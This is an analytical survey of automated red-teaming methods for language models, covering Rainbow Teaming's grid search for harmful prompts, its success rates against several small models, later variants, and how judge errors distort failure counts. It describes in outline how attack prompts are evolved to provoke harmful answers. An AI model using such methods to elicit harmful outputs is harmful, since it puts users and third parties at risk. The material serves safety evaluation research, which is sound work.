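A language model answers in free text, so it has no list of wrong outputs. Developers look for harmful answers by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke them. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) automates this with a version of MAP-Elites. Its grid has ten risk categories, such as violence or fraud, and ten attack styles, which are ways of presenting a request. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

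In each round, the method picks an existing prompt and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt, first to suit the new cell's risk category and then to suit its style. If the result differs enough from the original, the model under test answers it. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the method keeps whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer.

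The risk category describes the misbehaviour, while the attack style describes only the input. Suppose one model gives harmful answers in a single risk category under all ten styles, and another gives them in all ten categories under a single style. Both fail on ten combinations of category and style, but the first model has one kind of misbehaviour and the second has ten. To measure the range of misbehaviour, a tester should count the risk categories with at least one failure. The number of styles that produce failures in a category shows how many ways there are to cause that misbehaviour.

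Even the risk category only roughly describes what the model did. The method chooses the cell before it writes the prompt, and the judge compares answers only by how harmful they are, so a prompt in the fraud cell could stay there by producing a violent answer. Samvelyan and colleagues partly addressed this with Llama Guard, a safety classifier that counted an attack as successful only if the answer broke the rule for the attack's assigned category.

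After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid produced harmful answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These small models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

A full grid can still contain similar prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the rule that a new prompt must differ from its parent, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused similar prompts in many cells, so some cells probably recorded the same weakness.

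They also searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, using a grid that sorts questions by topic, question word and length. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when each question was written from scratch. These figures include cells where the model answered correctly, so they measure how widely the method searched, not how often the model failed.

### Fine-tuning on the results

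Samvelyan and colleagues then filled 15 grids with prompts that attacked Llama 2-chat 7B. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the grids and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate on these 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, going from 41.2% to 40.5%.

When Rainbow Teaming was run again on the fine-tuned model, however, 39% of the new prompts succeeded, compared with 0.3% of the stored ones. Testing only with stored attacks can therefore greatly overstate an improvement. The 39% is still well below the original 92%, but the experiment did not include fine-tuning on an equally large set of prompts that resembled one another, so it does not show whether variety helped.

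### More prompts in each cell

In *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025), each cell can hold many prompts. A judge estimates the probability that each answer is unsafe, instead of comparing answers in pairs, and the method keeps every prompt whose answer scores above 0.6. Against one model, Ministral 8B, it collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

The grid has the same two kinds of axis, so the extra prompts add more examples of each misbehaviour but no new risk categories. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score of 0.84 for both methods on this model. To save computation, they calculated RainbowPlus's score from only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, so that score does not measure how varied the full set of 10,418 prompts is.

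Research in 2026 changed how prompts are organised but often still compared inputs. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed grid with groups of prompts that have similar text. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) uses a grid whose three axes all describe the prompt. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four models tested, did not comply with the request in any of them.

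### What a covered grid can guarantee

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. A failure was an edit that made a correct answer wrong but raised the solution's overall score. They searched a grid of five edit types and five edit sizes, and distinguished the cells the search had visited from those where it had found a real failure.

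On one model, the search found 44 failures in 10 of the 25 cells. The model's overall score was the average of its step scores, and most of the strongest edits raised it by adding high-scoring steps. When the researchers used the lowest step score instead, only one failure remained, so the failures in ten cells did not have ten separate causes. On harder problems, the same change left 19 of 41 failures, though they were much less severe.

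Shihab and Afrin also prove that covering most of a grid does not limit the severity of the worst remaining failure. If a developer repairs 24 of 25 cells, the last one may contain the most severe failure. In a simulation with 576 cells, where the worst failure had a severity of 1, repairing 96% of the cells still left a failure with a severity of 0.62. Coverage does limit how many cells can still contain severe failures, provided the repairs work.

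They then fine-tuned the model on failures from the grid and attacked it again. The attack succeeded on 8 of 54 problems before fine-tuning and on between 2 and 4 afterwards. Training on randomly found failures, or on only the strongest ones, worked at least as well. However, all 20 failures found for fine-tuning used the same type of edit, so the comparison is weak evidence that variety makes no difference.

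### The judge's mistakes

A tester can check a classifier's answer against a known label, and a simulator can record whether a car crashed. Deciding whether a written answer is harmful takes judgement, and most automated red teaming uses another model for this. Any mistakes that model makes then affect the count of failures.

Mitra used a simpler judge, a rule that looked for phrases typical of refusals. Mitra read 50 responses and estimated that the rule had misclassified about 12%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 24%. Most of the mistakes were ambiguous responses that the rule had scored as refusals, and Mitra saw no refusals scored as compliance. The counts of failures are therefore more likely too low than too high.

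As with BayesWarp's count of wrong labels, a single false alarm is enough to add a new kind of failure. Suppose a model never misbehaves, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its answers. If the search tries 20 prompts in each of 100 cells, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a cell is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The tester would report failures in about 33 cells when there are none.

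*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives evidence that such mistakes are common. The researchers attacked four language models, collected answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. On a balanced set of these answers, four other judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the set left out the many plain refusals that the automatic judge had not flagged.

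Attacks that try many prompts benefit most when judges wrongly flag answers as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that samples up to 10,000 variations of a request appeared to be the most successful. It came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also found harmful. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because nearly all of them sometimes made the same mistake. Collecting several flagged answers for each harmful request was more reliable than stopping at the first.

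The results from Rainbow Teaming also depend on the judge. In a cybersecurity application, an automatic test classed every prompt in the grid as successful against four models, but human experts accepted only 80% to 94%. For general safety, Samvelyan and colleagues found that two people agreed on 83% of answers, about as often as a person agreed with GPT-4 (81%) or Llama Guard (78%). So some of the answers on which a person and an automatic judge disagree are ones that two people would also disagree on.

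RainbowPlus may be more exposed to this problem. It selects prompts with one version of Llama Guard and measures their success with a larger version from the same family. If both versions make the same errors, the search can fill its cells with prompts that exploit those errors, and the final measurement will not detect them.

Shihab and Afrin avoided part of the problem by using mathematics questions, where a program can check whether the final answer is right. But when they tried to test another reward model, their software could not interpret its output and recorded every score as zero. The search would have reported no failures, so they excluded the result instead of treating the model as robust.
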